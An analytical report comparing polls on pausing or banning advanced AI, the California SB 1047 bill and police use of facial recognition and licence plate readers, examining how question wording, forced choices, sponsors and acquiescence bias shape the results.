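Verasight left out the letter's warning of "profound risks" and cited "some experts" instead of a thousand technology leaders, but it still gave no argument against a pause. The condition that the pause would end when stronger regulation arrived may also have raised support, because it gives anyone who wants that regulation a reason to agree. Someone who expects Congress to act soon may think the pause would be short, though someone who expects Congress to do nothing would be agreeing to an indefinite one.

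The pause in Verasight's question was also limited to systems that can outperform humans at most tasks. A respondent who thought no such system existed in 2025 could support the pause and still expect ChatGPT to keep improving. Neither YouGov nor Verasight told respondents which products or companies a pause would affect, so the two results can't show how many people would accept disruption to them.

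Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal to pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules and to permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed. The poll came out in early September 2026, before the two lawmakers unveiled the bill, so respondents were judging an outline of the proposal.

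Respondents also had to accept or reject the pause and the permanent prohibition together, so a voter who wanted only one had no way to say so. Common Dreams paraphrases the question, so it is unclear whether respondents read any argument against the proposal or knew that Sanders was behind it. Either could move the result by several points. Opposition was 9 points higher than in Verasight's survey, while support was about the same and far fewer people were undecided. Likely voters tend to have firmer opinions than adults in general, and by September 2026 AI had been in the news for weeks.

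Support was much lower in a poll for Politico in the same month. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported that 48 percent wanted to pause AI development, 31 percent wanted to continue and 22 percent did not know.

The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the poll, describes both options, each of which included a reason. People could say that AI was already good enough and that its development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because advanced AI could bring important benefits. The pause had no end date and did not depend on new regulation. Choosing it also meant accepting that AI is already good enough,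 which a person who hopes for new medical treatments from AI might reject while still wanting a pause for safety.

In the same poll, fear of catastrophe and support for a pause only partly overlapped. Seventeen percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's total of 63 percent for these groups. Since 48 percent chose a pause, at least 15 percent of Americans saw a moderate risk or worse but did not choose a pause (63 − 48). At least 11 percent chose a pause although they rated the risk as moderate at most or had no view on it (48 − 17 − 20). They may have been thinking of jobs, children or energy use.

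Public First also put the question to adults in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported that support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain. It also said that a majority of adults in the US, Canada and Europe supported one, which is wrong for the US, where the figure was 48 percent.

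Both YouGov and Verasight told respondents that prominent people wanted a pause. The Politico poll gives a rough idea of how such an endorsement might affect respondents. According to Cumhuriyet, about half of Americans thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products look more powerful. An endorsement from inside the industry could therefore win over some people and put off others, though probably not in equal numbers. People might be more receptive to independent scientists than to executives.

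### Bans on smarter-than-human AI

In 2023, 63 percent of Americans supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 69 percent supported banning sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). The figures come from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to the minds of animals and machines. Each of the survey's two waves in 2023 included about 1,100 to 1,200 adults.

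Respondents may have had very different systems in mind when asked about a ban on sentient AI. One in five adults believed that some AI was already sentient, so for them a ban could have meant withdrawing products in use. For most of the others, it concerned something that did not exist yet, although the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years.

The AIMS survey asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs". In 2023, 38 percent supported such rights. That figure and the 69 percent who supported a ban on sentient AI add up to 107 percent. If both figures describe the same population, at least 7 percent of the public must hold both views. A person can consistently think that nobody should create sentient AI but that it should have rights if somebody does. But acquiescence bias could produce the same overlap,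 and it would inflate support for a ban too.

In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute. Sixty-three percent thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligent AI, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. The AIMS figure is also 63%, but the policies differ. A government could try to prevent superintelligence without banning it, by limiting computing power or licensing developers.

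In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 adults, 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait until developers prove that AI at or beyond human level is safe and controllable, according to PulseAugur's *US adults favor strong AI regulation, pause on superhuman systems*. This group could include people who never want superintelligence and people who would welcome it after enough testing.

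In the same poll, 73 percent favoured slow and heavily regulated development, similar to the testing of medicines. That comparison does not fully match the 64 percent result. Drug companies create a new medicine before testing it, and regulators then decide whether the company may sell it. A rule against developing superhuman AI before anyone has shown it to be safe would forbid the first step. At least 37 percent of respondents gave both answers (64 + 73 − 100). Some may have wanted strict proof of safety without a firm view on whether it should come before development or before release.

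The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both want tighter limits on AI, and they chose poll questions related to the policies they promote. Their results are still useful because a question close to an actual proposal is more informative than one about whether people worry about AI. But neither institute mentioned in its question what people might lose from a ban, such as faster medical research. CBS News found that people were optimistic about AI's help with medical discoveries, so mentioning that loss could reduce support for a ban.

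### Comparing the results

The table orders the results by how restrictive a policy each question describes. Some polls report opponents and unsure respondents separately. For the rest, the last column gives the combined share who did not choose the cautious answer.

| Date and pollster | Sponsor | Who answered | What the question was about | Cautious answer | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
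| February 2026, Pew Research Center | Pew | US adults, probability panel | AI advancing "too quickly" | 63% | 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% unsure |
| March 2026, Blue Rose Research | Blue Rose | 6,594 people, online panels | AI "moving too fast" | 57% | 26% right pace, 2% too slow, 15% unsure |
| May 2026, YouGov | The Economist | Americans, opt-in panel | AI development moving too fast | 71% | 29% in all |
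| September 2026, AP-NORC | AP and NORC | US adults, probability panel | AI developing "too fast" | 64% | 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Summer 2023, YouGov | AI Policy Institute | 1,001 voters, opt-in panel | Slow down or speed up | 72% | 8% speed up, 20% neither |
| May 2025, Harris | Axios and Harris | US public | Get AI right, even if slower | 77% | 23% rapid development |
| December 2025, Beacon and Shaw | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, random sample | Careful approach, or speed to stay ahead of China | 80% | 20% speed |
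| September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll | Quinnipiac | US adults | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down | 23% in all |
| April 2023, YouGov | YouGov | 20,810 adults, opt-in panel | Six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development" | 69% | 13% against, 18% unsure |
| July–August 2025, Verasight | Verasight | 1,509 adults, mixed panel | Pause "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% | 16% against, 17% unsure |
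| September 2026, Data for Progress | Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters | Temporary pause plus permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% against, 7% neither |
| September 2026, Public First | Politico | 2,064 adults, online | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% | 31% continue, 22% unsure |
| 2023, Anthis and colleagues | Sentience Institute | About 1,100 to 1,200 adults per wave | Ban on smarter-than-human AI | 63% | 37% in all |
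| September 2023, YouGov | AI Policy Institute | 1,118 voters, opt-in panel | Regulation to "actively prevent" superintelligence | 63% | 37% in all |
| 2025, Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | No AI at or beyond human level until proven safe | 64% | 36% in all |

In every poll that reports both sides, more people chose the cautious answer than the opposite one, and usually a majority did. This has held since 2023, for sponsors as different as Fox News and the Future of Life Institute. Volunteer panels cannot explain the general preference for caution, because it also appears in polls by Pew and AP-NORC, which recruit their panels at random, and by Fox, which drew its voters at random from a national voter file.

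The evidence on a pause is weaker in this respect because Pew and AP-NORC asked only about pace, and most of the pause figures come from online panels of volunteers. A few percent of such respondents give bogus positive answers, which could slightly inflate support for a pause but could not produce a lead as large as Verasight's 67 to 16. Verasight also recruits some of its panel through random addresses and text messages.

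It is much harder to tell whether support for a pause has grown. The 69 percent of 2023 and the 67 percent of 2025 don't establish a flat trend, because the 2023 question concerned a six-month pause and the 2025 question a pause until a condition was met, which might take years. Nor does the 48 percent in the Politico poll show that support fell, since Data for Progress found 68 percent support for its own proposal in the same month. To measure a trend, pollsters would have to repeat one question word for word, as Morning Consult has done for facial recognition.

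Some pollsters have tracked general attitudes to AI over time. In December 2025, Balara reported that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The dramatic news of the summer of 2026 therefore seems to have had little effect on whether people expect AI to harm them personally.

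The number of options may matter as much as the wording. About two-thirds supported a pause when YouGov and Verasight asked people to accept or reject one. In the Politico poll, 48 percent chose a pause over continued development. When Quinnipiac also let people ask companies to slow down, 30 percent chose the closest equivalent to a pause. These results come from different years and different questions, so the options cannot explain the whole drop. But many people who say yes to a pause would probably settle for something milder, and some of the 47 percent who chose a slowdown in the Quinnipiac poll might accept a pause if a slowdown weren't offered.

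Pausing AI training or banning superintelligence is easier to support in a survey than banning police use of facial recognition, because people can picture what a facial recognition ban would take away, such as a quick search for a missing child. Few people can picture what they would lose if companies paused the training of their next model, and a ban on superintelligence would take away nothing that anyone has used. This also makes the support easier to lose if opponents persuade people that a pause would deprive them of a medical treatment or give China the lead, although the Fox result suggests that the argument about China is weaker with voters than in Washington.

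## Forced choices and wording experiments

Support for an AI pause was lower in the polls that also offered milder options, but those polls also differed in date, sample and wording. A single survey that changes only the alternative to a pause gives better evidence. A randomised experiment is stronger still, because the pollster assigns respondents to different versions of a question by chance. A large difference between the groups then almost certainly comes from the wording.

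### A ban on more powerful AI against two alternatives

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of the three approaches to regulation that voters compared:

- No regulation: the people who use AI models would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that make the models would face no additional rules.
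- Regulatory guardrails: companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including ones that prevent people from making bioweapons and prevent AI from evading human control.
- A ban: it would be illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until further research had proved that such systems would be safe.

The ban has an end condition, which makes it a moratorium, close to what other pollsters have called a pause. Voters saw the approaches two at a time.

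| Pairing | Result | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% guardrails, 21% ban | 13% |

Voters chose a ban over no regulation by 63 percent but over guardrails by only 21 percent, so campaigners for and against a pause could each accurately report the figure that helps their case. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42 percent of voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails (63 − 21). Only 13 percent were unsure in the pairing with guardrails, so at least 29 percent must have preferred the ban to no regulation and guardrails to the ban (42 − 13).

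The same people probably answered both questions. The AI Policy Institute says it split its sample for some topics, giving different respondents different versions. But its toplines list a separate number of respondents for questions that only some people answered, such as the 823 asked whom they had voted for in 2024, and they list no such number for these pairings. If the institute did split the sample, the 42 points would measure the average effect of changing the alternative, with a sampling error of several points, which is too small to matter here.

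Voters who switched were consistent, since someone who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least would give these answers. At least 44 percent of voters chose guardrails in both pairings that included them (78 + 66 − 100), while at most 21 percent can have had the ban as their first choice. The institute concludes that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative".

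If Congress passes no guardrails, voters would be left with something closer to the unregulated option, and the 63 percent who say a ban would be better than that still matter. But the figure is incomplete evidence that the public wants a ban, because the public would prefer guardrails.

### Whose side the options favour

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for government action against catastrophic risks from AI, and its report promotes mandatory standards. The descriptions of the options favour that policy. The guardrails option is described as preventing bioweapons and loss of control, and voters had no reason to ask whether anyone knows how to build guardrails that work. The description of the ban mentions no specific danger it would prevent. The description of the no-regulation option mentions no benefits, such as faster medical research or a stronger position against China.

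The institute says its forced choices paired each option "against its strongest objection". That description fits some other questions in the survey, but these three pairings contain no objections. The toplines also list the winning option second in all three. If every voter saw the options in that order, a few may have chosen the second because they had just read it, though this could hardly explain a lead of 45 points.

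Other questions in the same survey did include arguments against regulation, and support was lower but still a majority. Seventy-one percent supported a bill requiring safety tests before release, and 13 percent opposed it, after reading that it could slow innovation and give the government too much control. Support was lowest, at 55 percent, for working with other countries on shared safety standards, where the opposing argument was that China would continue developing AI without restrictions. Because these questions concern different policies, comparing them does not show how much any argument reduced support, but the majorities make it unlikely that support for safety rules depends on omitting the objections.

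The choice of panel is probably a smaller problem than the wording. According to the institute, YouGov repeated a set of its questions in 2023 with identical wording and got similar results.

### The same test on local data centres

The survey also asked voters about data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI. Given a choice between allowing no new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose the data centres. When the alternative to the identically worded ban was data centres with AI guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent chose the guardrails.

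The ban on data centres lost 19 points, less than half as many as the ban on more powerful AI. This is probably because guardrails address the danger that makes people want to ban more powerful AI, but do little about a large building nearby that uses electricity and water. The guardrails in this question also included job protections, such as retraining for workers, which may have won over some people who cared little about AI safety.

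The institute is right that voters most clearly oppose "data centers without rules", since only 6 percent chose unregulated data centres over regulated ones. But its claim that large majorities of both parties accept a local data centre with guardrails is based on the pairing in which both options allowed the data centre. When voters could refuse, fewer than half accepted one.

### Agreeing with statements about AI

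In another part of the June 2026 survey, 82 percent of voters agreed that companies should hold off on building smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it. Only 21 percent chose the ban over guardrails, so at least 61 percent agreed with the statement but did not choose the ban.

Part of the gap comes from a difference in policy. The statement covers only AI smarter than humans, whereas the ban covers any AI more powerful than existing systems. Some voters may also have thought that guardrails would be enough to demonstrate control. The survey format may have contributed too. Voters saw three consecutive statements in favour of controlling AI, and between 82 and 86 percent agreed with each. Acquiescence bias would have raised all three figures, but the survey included no opposing statement that could help estimate by how much.

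The AIMS survey includes a pair of statements that could reveal acquiescence bias. According to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), one reads "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and the other replaces "support" with "oppose". Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A person with a settled view should agree with one and disagree with the other. Without acquiescence bias, about as many people would disagree with the second statement as agree with the first.

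The study instead reverses the answers to the "oppose" statement, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and averages them with the answers to the "support" statement and to a third one supporting public campaigns to slow AI down. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. A person who strongly agreed with all three statements would be contradicting themselves, but would still score (7 + 7 + 1) ÷ 3 = 5, which is a point above neutral and counts as mild support for slowing AI. The average also can't show how many people did this.

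The same study's score for support for bans lacks this protection. It averages responses to three statements beginning with "I support", about smarter-than-human AI, very large data centres and sentient AI, so a person who agrees with everything would score 7, the maximum. Acquiescence could therefore inflate the AIMS results on bans more than those on slowing down. Anthis and colleagues randomised the order of the statements within each section and removed people who failed an attention check. These steps address order effects and careless respondents, but not attentive people who tend to agree with statements.

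However, acquiescence probably does not account for the whole majority. In the AIMS survey, 63 percent supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters had to choose between a ban and no regulation, so a tendency to agree could not favor either option, and 63 percent chose the ban. The bans are different and the exact match is a coincidence, but a ban can evidently win a majority without acquiescence bias when the alternative is no regulation.

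### Limits on facial recognition with a cost attached

The Center for Data Innovation tested support for limits on facial recognition when those limits came with drawbacks. It surveyed 3,151 American internet users through Google Surveys from 13 to 16 December 2018. ITIF's *Survey* (2019) announced the findings on 7 January, and Castro's *Survey* gives the full results. The remainder in each row neither agreed nor disagreed.

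| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government should strictly limit facial recognition | 26% | 45% |
| The same, even if stores can't use it to reduce shoplifting | 24% | 49% |
| The same, even if airports can't use it to speed up security lines | 20% | 54% |
| The same, even if it comes at the expense of public safety | 18% | 55% |
| Police should be allowed to use it to find suspects if it is correct 80% of the time | 39% | 32% |
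| The same, if it is correct 90% of the time | 47% | 25% |
| The same, if it is correct 100% of the time | 59% | 16% |

Mentioning costs made less difference than one might expect. Even mentioning a cost to public safety lowered support for strict limits by only 8 points, or about a third of those who had agreed. The AI ban lost two-thirds of its support when respondents could choose guardrails instead. The two tests differ because people who read about a cost are not offered an alternative, but the result suggests that most supporters of strict limits had already accepted some loss of safety or convenience.

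In the same survey, 36 percent supported limits on surveillance cameras, but only 18 percent did if the limits would stop stores from using cameras against shoplifting. The same condition lowered support for limits on facial recognition by only 2 points. People have seen cameras in shops for decades and know what they are for, while few in 2018 would have known of a shop that used facial recognition. If that explains the difference, a drawback reduces support mainly when people can picture it.

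The sponsor, the Center for Data Innovation, has the opposite interest from the AI Policy Institute. It is affiliated with ITIF, a think tank that opposes bans on facial recognition and gets most of its funding from industry, according to Biometric Update, citing Gizmodo. Each added condition gives a reason against limits, with no mention of reasons for them, such as wrongful arrests. The condition about public safety also assumes that limits would make people less safe.

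The agree/disagree format, on the other hand, worked against the sponsor in the four statements about limits, because people who tend to agree with survey statements would have supported them. Limits still lost by a wide margin. FedScoop pointed out a more serious problem: the survey does not define "strict". Someone who wants police to get a warrant before each search might consider that a sensible rule rather than a strict limit. The 26 percent therefore measures neither how many people want new rules nor how many support a ban.

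Accuracy made more difference than any of the tradeoffs. Support for police use rose by 20 points as the stated accuracy went from 80 to 100 percent, and opposition fell by half. The 16 percent who still opposed flawless software must object to something other than mistakes, probably the surveillance itself. But the survey did not explain what "correct 80 percent of the time" meant. The software could often fail to find the suspect or often pick out an innocent person, and these errors have very different consequences for the person whose face is scanned.

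Futurism's *Americans Support Facial Recognition Tech — When It Works* reports that each participant rated all ten statements, so none of this was a randomised test. People who see several versions of a statement may notice what has changed and adjust their answers. A person who agreed at 80 percent accuracy, for example, would feel foolish disagreeing at 90. The 20-point rise could be larger than it would have been if each person had seen only one version.

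Daniel Castro, the centre's director, said that people "seem to have warmed up to facial recognition technology quite quickly". Futurism compared the survey with a Brookings survey from that September, in which 35 percent thought the government should regulate facial recognition "very much". The lower figure of 26 percent three months later does not by itself show that support fell, because the later question was about whether to "strictly limit" the technology, and a person can want a great deal of regulation without wanting strict limits.

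### One California bill in several descriptions

In 2024, rival pollsters asked Californians about the same AI bill within a few weeks of each other. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of large AI models to implement safety protocols, undergo audits and certify their compliance. It would not have paused AI development, but the polls are a clear example of how much a description can change opinion on AI policy.

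Polls published by the bill's supporters found majorities in favour of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) reported in July that 59 percent of California voters in an AI Policy Institute survey supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. In August the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* put support at 65 percent and opposition at 25 percent. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, reported in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) that 80 percent of American voters wanted the governor to sign it.

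The polling firm Bold Decision found the opposite. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported that 28 percent of 1,005 likely voters interviewed from 9 to 12 August supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. His memo does not name a client. Voters first read that AI could bring up to 11 million new jobs to California. They then read that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not follow "orders from state bureaucrats", and that it might drive companies and jobs out of the state. The question gave no argument for the bill and did not mention safety.

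That month, Lovely (2024), in *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*, accused the industry of using what could be seen as deceptive tactics. A push poll is a political message in the form of a survey, which a campaign uses to spread a claim or produce a favourable number. The Bold Decision question would fit that description, whoever paid for it.

The AI Policy Institute responded to criticism of its earlier polls by writing a new one with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. Ball and the institute's director, Daniel Colson, drafted the questions and surveyed 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the wording. Voters read the opponents' argument that SB1047 would harm open-source AI (models that anyone can download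 and modify) and concentrate power in the industry. They also read the supporters' argument that future models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

Sixty-two percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, almost the same as in the institute's August poll, so the institute's earlier wording doesn't seem to have inflated support much. Ball's help makes this the most credible of the polls on the bill, although a different critic might have chosen arguments that more voters cared about. The threat to open-source AI is abstract for most people, whereas Bold Decision's voters read about jobs.

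The lead narrowed as the joint poll went on. When voters read a longer set of arguments, 54 percent sided with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When they also read who was on each side, the split was 48 to 33. The supporters included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, and the opponents included the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. These later questions asked which side voters agreed with rather than whether they supported the bill, and that change alone might explain the narrower lead. Some support might also have been shallow and weakened as voters learned more about the dispute.

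Support in the joint poll was 34 points higher than in Bold Decision's. Both firms surveyed about a thousand likely voters online in the same state, about a month apart, and no obvious event in that time could have moved opinion so far. The most likely cause is the difference in how the polls described the bill. Few voters would have known much about a state bill on AI safety tests, so most of what they knew came from the question itself.

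### Randomised tests of the pause question

The best evidence on the wording of the pause question comes from YouGov's second poll about the open letter, conducted from 7 to 11 April 2023. YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of the question. It asked one group only whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. A second group got the original question, which mentioned a thousand technology leaders and "profound risks". The third group also read that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits".

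| Version | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Supporters' argument only | 61% | 19% |
| Arguments from both sides | 60% | 20% |

The one-sided argument raised support by 4 points at most, and adding the critics' reply lowered it by 1. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect "at least for the wording tested". Each version went to about 333 people, so the margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 7 or 8 points (1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 333) ≈ 0.075). The true effect could therefore be zero or as large as 10 points. But the experiment does rule out that the letter's warning alone created the majority.

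Support under the original wording fell from 69 percent on 3 April to 61 percent about a week later. This 8-point drop is larger than any difference between the versions and more than sampling error would normally produce. YouGov had changed the order of the questions. In the first poll, people were asked about the pause after a question about AI overtaking human intelligence. In the second, they had already considered nine possible causes of human extinction, and more of them were concerned about nuclear weapons than about AI. The publicity for the letter may also have started to fade. Since support changed this much with identical wording, a gap of this size between two polls is not good evidence of a wording effect.

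Later that month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) tried another version of the question with 2,444 adults recruited through the online platform Prolific, and adjusted the results to match the population. This version attributed the letter to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000 and included the opposing view of other leaders. Fifty-one percent supported a pause, 25 percent opposed it and 20 percent were neutral.

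Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain why support was lower than in YouGov's polls. But it did not assign people to different wordings, and when YouGov did, adding a counterargument made almost no difference. The neutral option does not explain the gap well either, since among people who took a side, 67 percent supported a pause in the Rethink Priorities poll (51 ÷ 76), compared with 75 percent for YouGov's balanced version (60 ÷ 80). The samples may have differed. In a third poll, which YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute, 49 percent supported and 25 percent opposed a "legally enforced pause", according to the research group AI Impacts. Mentioning legal force could have lowered support, but that poll did not randomise wording either.

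Two other results from Rethink Priorities show how much polls can differ even when their questions look alike. Seventy percent of its respondents wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. A Monmouth University poll had asked a very similar question in January and found 55 percent in favour. Rethink Priorities also found that 48 percent expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9 percent in the Monmouth poll. Monmouth had offered fewer gradations between good and harm and had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", a description that Rethink Priorities thought might have led people to imagine something hostile.

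The effects differ so much in size partly because the pollsters changed different things. YouGov described the pause in the same words in every version and varied only the arguments around it, while Monmouth and Bold Decision changed how they described AI or the bill itself. People may discount an argument that plainly comes from one side, but they tend to accept a pollster's description as fact, especially on a subject they have not thought about much.

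### Experiments on police technology

The closest randomised test of arguments about facial recognition concerns another police technology, automated licence plate readers. The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* reports that accurate but one-sided messages shifted policy preferences by 4.4 points in one direction and 3.0 points in the other. These effects are about as small as those in YouGov's experiment on the pause. Opinion on facial recognition may be easier or harder to shift than opinion on plate readers.

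Purpose mattered far more. Eighty-eight percent accepted using plate readers to find missing or abducted children, but only 18 percent accepted using them to monitor protests. Protests are one case where opinion on plate readers differs from opinion on facial recognition, since 61 percent of Americans accepted police face scanning at protests in Pew's 2021 survey. The wording may explain the difference, because "monitoring" a protest implies that the protesters are the target, whereas Pew asked about scanning people at one.

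The National Policing Institute concludes that messages do not change people's views but safeguards do, because 57.5 percent said their support would increase if their police department adopted the safeguards they had picked. The study measured the effect of messages by comparing groups, but it relied on people's own predictions for the effect of safeguards. People can easily say that an audit would make them more supportive, whether or not it would. Safeguards probably do raise support, but the study cannot show that they do so more than messages.

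Polling on plate readers also parallels the AI Policy Institute's forced choices. Police1, a news site for police officers, reported from the same survey that 54 percent opposed the use of plate readers, but only one-third wanted police to end existing programmes. Nearly 45 percent wanted the programmes to continue with new restrictions, and almost 16 percent wanted no change. At least a fifth of respondents therefore opposed the cameras but did not want to end the programmes. Hanwha Vision's *Public aid or public worry?*, a survey by a company that makes such cameras, counted as supporters both the 43 percent who supported plate readers outright and the 35 percent who said yes "with strict rules", though the second group could have appeared as opponents in a plain yes-or-no question.

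Other experiments test whether people hide their opinions from pollsters. *Body-Worn Cameras and Policing* (Bromberg, Charbonneau and Smith, 2018) used a list experiment to compare people's stated support for police body cameras with their true support. One random group reads several statements and reports only how many it agrees with. Another group reads the same list plus the sensitive statement. If the first group agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7 (invented figures), then about 60 percent agreed with the sensitive one, although nobody had to admit it. The researchers can compare this estimate with the answers to a direct question.

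In 2020 the same team published a list experiment on body cameras with real-time facial recognition and found generally high approval. These cameras are a demanding use of the technology because they scan everyone who comes near the officer. List experiments need large samples, though. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 12 points. A list experiment also cannot show how people would respond to a different description of the cameras, because it is designed to test whether they answer honestly.

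In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) had 4,200 respondents read about police AI, varying whether a local sheriff or the FBI used it and whether it predicted crime among the public or looked for misconduct by officers. Most polls on facial recognition specify neither the agency nor the target and ask only about "police" or "law enforcement". Respondents have to fill in these details themselves, so someone who imagines the FBI scanning a crowd may be answering a different question from someone who imagines a sheriff looking for a burglar.

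### Which subject moves more with the question

In the randomised tests, arguments alone have moved opinion by only a few points on both an AI pause and plate readers. The two subjects differ more when pollsters change the alternatives or the description.

Support for restricting AI depends heavily on which alternatives people are offered and how the question is worded. A temporary ban wins by 46 points against no regulation but loses by 45 against guardrails, and Californians either backed or rejected a safety bill depending on who had described it. Support for limiting facial recognition has varied much less. In the Center for Data Innovation's survey, only 26 percent supported limits when the question mentioned no downside, and 18 percent did when the downside was reduced public safety. Opinion on police use varied more with facts such as the software's accuracy or the purpose of the search.

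That does not show that opinion on facial recognition is more settled in every respect, because the pollsters ran different tests. The closest match to the AI Policy Institute's survey is a 2020 NetChoice question, in which 13 percent preferred a ban on a new police tool such as facial recognition and 65 percent preferred new government rules. In the AI survey, 21 percent preferred the ban and 66 percent preferred guardrails. The two sponsors have opposing interests, but their results are very similar when respondents can choose rules.

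Much of the apparent difference in support for a ban may therefore come from the choices pollsters usually offer. They tend to ask about an AI pause on its own or against an industry without rules, but about facial recognition as a tool that police already use for familiar purposes. To find out whether the subjects really differ, a pollster would have to offer the missing choice between a ban on police facial recognition and police use with no rules. Support for the ban would probably rise well above 13 percent, but it would be less likely to reach 63 percent, since many people already accept police use without having heard of any rules.

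## Surveys, consultation and public dialogue in Britain

In 2025 and 2026 the British government gathered views on police facial recognition through a survey of a random sample, a consultation open to anyone, and a public dialogue with groups that seldom answer consultations. In the survey, supporters outnumbered opponents by almost six to one. The consultation drew thousands of responses, many expressing worries about privacy and surveillance. Both results can be accurate, because different people answered different questions.

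### Surveys of police use

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a survey of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales from 6 to 24 January 2025. Sixty-four percent supported police use of facial recognition, 11 percent opposed it, and 25 percent took neither side. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, wants police to use the technology more, so it has a stake in the result. But the researchers drew their sample at random from a panel recruited by home address, and 40 percent of the people they invited took part. Weighting reduced the effective sample size to 2,706, which gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

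Two other sponsors have published comparable figures since then. In 2026, the University of Reading repeated questions it had first asked in 2020. Face Int UK, which sells facial verification, commissioned the polling firm Opinium to survey 2,000 adults online. *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition* (Tarre, 2026) reported that survey in June. Opinium also polled Londoners for the company, and *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reported those results in August.

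| Sponsor and date | Who answered | What the figure measures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home Office, January 2025 | 3,920 people, England and Wales | Support for police use overall | 64% |
| Home Office, January 2025 | Same | Searching police images for a suspect photographed at a crime scene is at least sometimes acceptable | 97% |
| Home Office, January 2025 | Same | Scanning passers-by from a police van to find suspects is at least sometimes acceptable | 88% |
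| Home Office, January 2025 | Same | An officer checking someone's face with a phone is at least sometimes acceptable | 84% |
| University of Reading, January 2026 | 1,001 people, England and Wales | Comfortable with police searching for people on watchlists | Almost 80% |
| University of Reading, January 2026 | Same | Trust police to use the technology responsibly | About 55% |
| Face Int UK, June 2026 | 2,000 UK adults | Support for use by police and security forces | 73% |
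| Face Int UK, 2026 | Londoners | Support for some use by police | 70% |

The answers range from 55 to 97 percent, and differences in question wording explain much of the spread. The 97 percent includes everyone who finds a retrospective search acceptable at least sometimes, so it counts people who would allow one only in murder cases along with people who would allow one for shoplifting. At least 33 percent of respondents found such searches acceptable at least sometimes but did not say they supported police use overall (97 − 64). The Home Office quoted the 97 and 88 percent figures when it announced the consultation in December 2025. Both figures are accurate, but they measure how many people accept the technology in at least some circumstances, which is much weaker than support.

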